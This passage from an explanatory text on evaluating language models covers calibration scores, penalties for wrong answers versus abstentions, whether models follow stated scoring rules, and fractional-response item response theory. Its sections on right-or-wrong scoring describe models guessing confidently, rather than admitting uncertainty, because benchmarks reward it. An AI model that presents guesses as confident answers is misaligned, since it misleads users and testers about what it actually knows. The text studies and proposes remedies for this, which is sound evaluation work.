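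Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected result of guessing at random and stating 25%. A model can score worse than this and still give informative confidences. One with 67% accuracy that always stated 67% would score 0.220, so Claude Opus 4.1's score of 0.191 means that its confidence carried information. Only Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by always stating its own accuracy. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%, with little relation to whether the answer was right.

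The treatment of refusals also affects the scores. When a model gave no readable answer, the benchmark picked one at random and recorded 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875 on average. This is fairer than leaving refusals out, but a model still scores better by refusing than by being confidently wrong. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, and many refusals across models came from concerns about reproducing copyrighted text.

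A model's confidence can also rise when a change to the question makes its answers less accurate. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, yet the models rated the problems containing it as easier. This is indirect evidence about calibration, because a difficulty rating isn't a stated probability of being right. The models' answers were also about as stable across five runs with the passage as without it, so a user comparing runs would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

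### Humanity's Last Exam and tests of factual recall

Humanity's Last Exam measures calibration as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70%, and every reported accuracy was below 30%. Some of that error was predictable, because the organisers had kept questions that leading models failed. The figure is also out of date, since a model that gets 74% of the exam right, as Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, can be overconfident by at most 26 points on average.

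Tests of factual recall often count abstentions, where the model declines to answer because it is unsure, separately from right and wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, reports that only three of 36 models scored above zero in 2025, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

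A newer result shows why a single error figure can mislead. *Kimi K3's Benchmarks and Hallucinations*, an article by the data-labelling vendor Kili Technology, reports that the accuracy of Moonshot AI's July 2026 model rose by 13 points on this test while its hallucination rate rose by 12 points to 51%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. If accuracy had risen from 30% to 43%, for example, wrong answers would have risen from about 27% to 29% of all questions, and the net score would have improved from about 3 to 14. Testers should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as shares of all questions, as Ravikumar also recommends. They should count refusals for safety reasons separately.

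### The penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence *t*, the tester sets *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solves for the penalty:

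*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Giving *t* points for abstaining, where *t* is the threshold written as a fraction, and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

If the three models from the start of this section acted on their stated confidence, they would score as follows on the 20 questions.

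| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only above | 90% model | 25% model | 60/20 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 50% | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 75% | −40 | 0 | 0 |

At the 75% threshold, the 60/20 model loses its advantage because it is underconfident about its right answers. A single penalty tests confidence at one threshold, while the Brier score covers every threshold *t* from 0 to 1. The Brier score equals twice the average number of points a model loses across those thresholds, compared with a model that answers whenever it would be right and otherwise abstains and earns *t* points.

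High penalties require very reliable answer keys. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer would score 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0 at the 90% threshold, the same as a model that never answers.

### Does right-or-wrong scoring reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary benchmarks help to keep models guessing. When *L* = 0, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, so any answer with some chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so the scoring favours guessing. Nine of the ten popular evaluations that the paper reviewed, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last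 Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know".

The later paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a good example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if each error loses more than about 0.08 points. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead had come from answering more often.

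The argument's arithmetic is sound, but its claim about what developers do is harder to establish. This example partly counts against that claim. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on such a test, so accuracy is evidently not the only thing that guides releases.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompts of existing benchmarks, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, the value in the later paper.)

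| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Errors cost 1, no rule stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule improved all four penalised scores. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This method lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 to 13 points but raised the score in the last column by 3 to 12, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it.

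The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

A model may abstain more when a prompt states a rule without actually applying the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated the rule at different thresholds, with or without the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

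| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, while changing the threshold had almost none. Without the line, a stricter threshold even led to slightly less abstention. A model with fixed beliefs that followed the rule would never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, but these models did this on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one version did it on 40%.

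The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But with the added line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made these two abstain on their own answers only about three percentage points more often.

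Training helped only partly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain at confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at thresholds it had not been trained on. At 30%, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. At 75%, it answered 1%, but more than 93% when asked to reply in a few words. Training on four thresholds made its decisions far more consistent, but asking for short replies still disrupted them.

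These results don't undermine the argument about incentives, but they weaken the case for stating the rule in the prompt as a general remedy. The leading models in the SimpleQA experiment at least moved in the right direction, and Moon didn't test models of that size. A tester who states a rule should use at least two thresholds with otherwise identical prompts, and check that the model abstains more at higher thresholds and tends to be right on the questions it still answers.

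The tester can also record a model's confidence in each answer and apply the threshold outside the model. Moon did this with the probability each model gave to its own answer being correct, adjusted using questions with known results. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at the 50% threshold to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method scored clearly higher than letting the models decide whether to answer with the added line, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of. The adjustment has to be fitted on similar questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the score at 75% was lower than the score for never answering.

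### Using answer probabilities in item response theory

Confidence can also improve the estimates of ability and difficulty that standard IRT makes from right and wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question, a model assigns a probability to each option before it answers. Suppose C is correct. One model gives C 45% and B 50%, and another gives C 2%. If each picks its most probable option, both score 0 in the response table, although the first came much closer.

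*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* describes a way to use this information, called fractional-response IRT. It keeps the two-parameter version of IRT but lets each cell *y* of the response table hold either a pass or failure (1 or 0) or the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The program then looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the total of

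−[*y* log *P* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *P*)]

as small as possible, where *P* is the success probability that IRT predicts. With the question properties fixed, the best ability estimate satisfies Σ *ay* = Σ *aP*, the same equation as in ordinary IRT with fractions allowed on the left. Models with probabilities and models with only pass/fail results can therefore share one scale.

Probabilities improve the estimates because they are less noisy than pass/fail results. A result that must be 0 or 1 varies at least as much as a fraction with the same average. In simulations with 100 questions, adding 50 models scored by probability to 100 models scored pass/fail gave slightly better estimates of the question properties than adding another 100 pass/fail models. This is valuable when there are few models to test. But the simulations assumed how noisy the probabilities were, so the gain could be smaller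 in practice. Adding pass/fail models to a pool that already had probabilities also made the estimates worse at first, because the method gives every observation equal weight.

Fractional scores also help with rarely solved questions. A question that every model fails has no finite difficulty estimate in ordinary IRT, but fractional scores can produce one if the models assigned some probability to the correct option. That estimate needs caution, because a model with no relevant knowledge may still assign about 25% probability to the correct option on a four-option question, and this version of IRT has no floor for guessing.

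The method also assumes that the probability a model gives the correct option has the same average as its pass/fail result. This is true if the model draws its answer at random according to its probabilities, but not if it always picks the most probable option. In that case, a model that gives the correct option 60% on every question averages 0.6 by probability but passes every time. The paper found such a difference when it combined two public collections of MMLU results. For the 22 models in both, the pass/fail records tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities. On hard questions, the pass/fail average can instead be lower, since a model that gives the correct option 20% and a wrong one 60% will always fail.

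The method requires the probability of each option at the moment the model answers. Some commercial services don't provide these probabilities, and reasoning models write out their working before they choose, so the probabilities straight after the question don't describe their final answer. Stated confidence can't replace them, because when the 90% model states 90% for a wrong answer, the tester can't tell how much probability it gave to the correct one. Without usable probabilities, the tester can run each question several times and enter the number of correct answers into the same formula.
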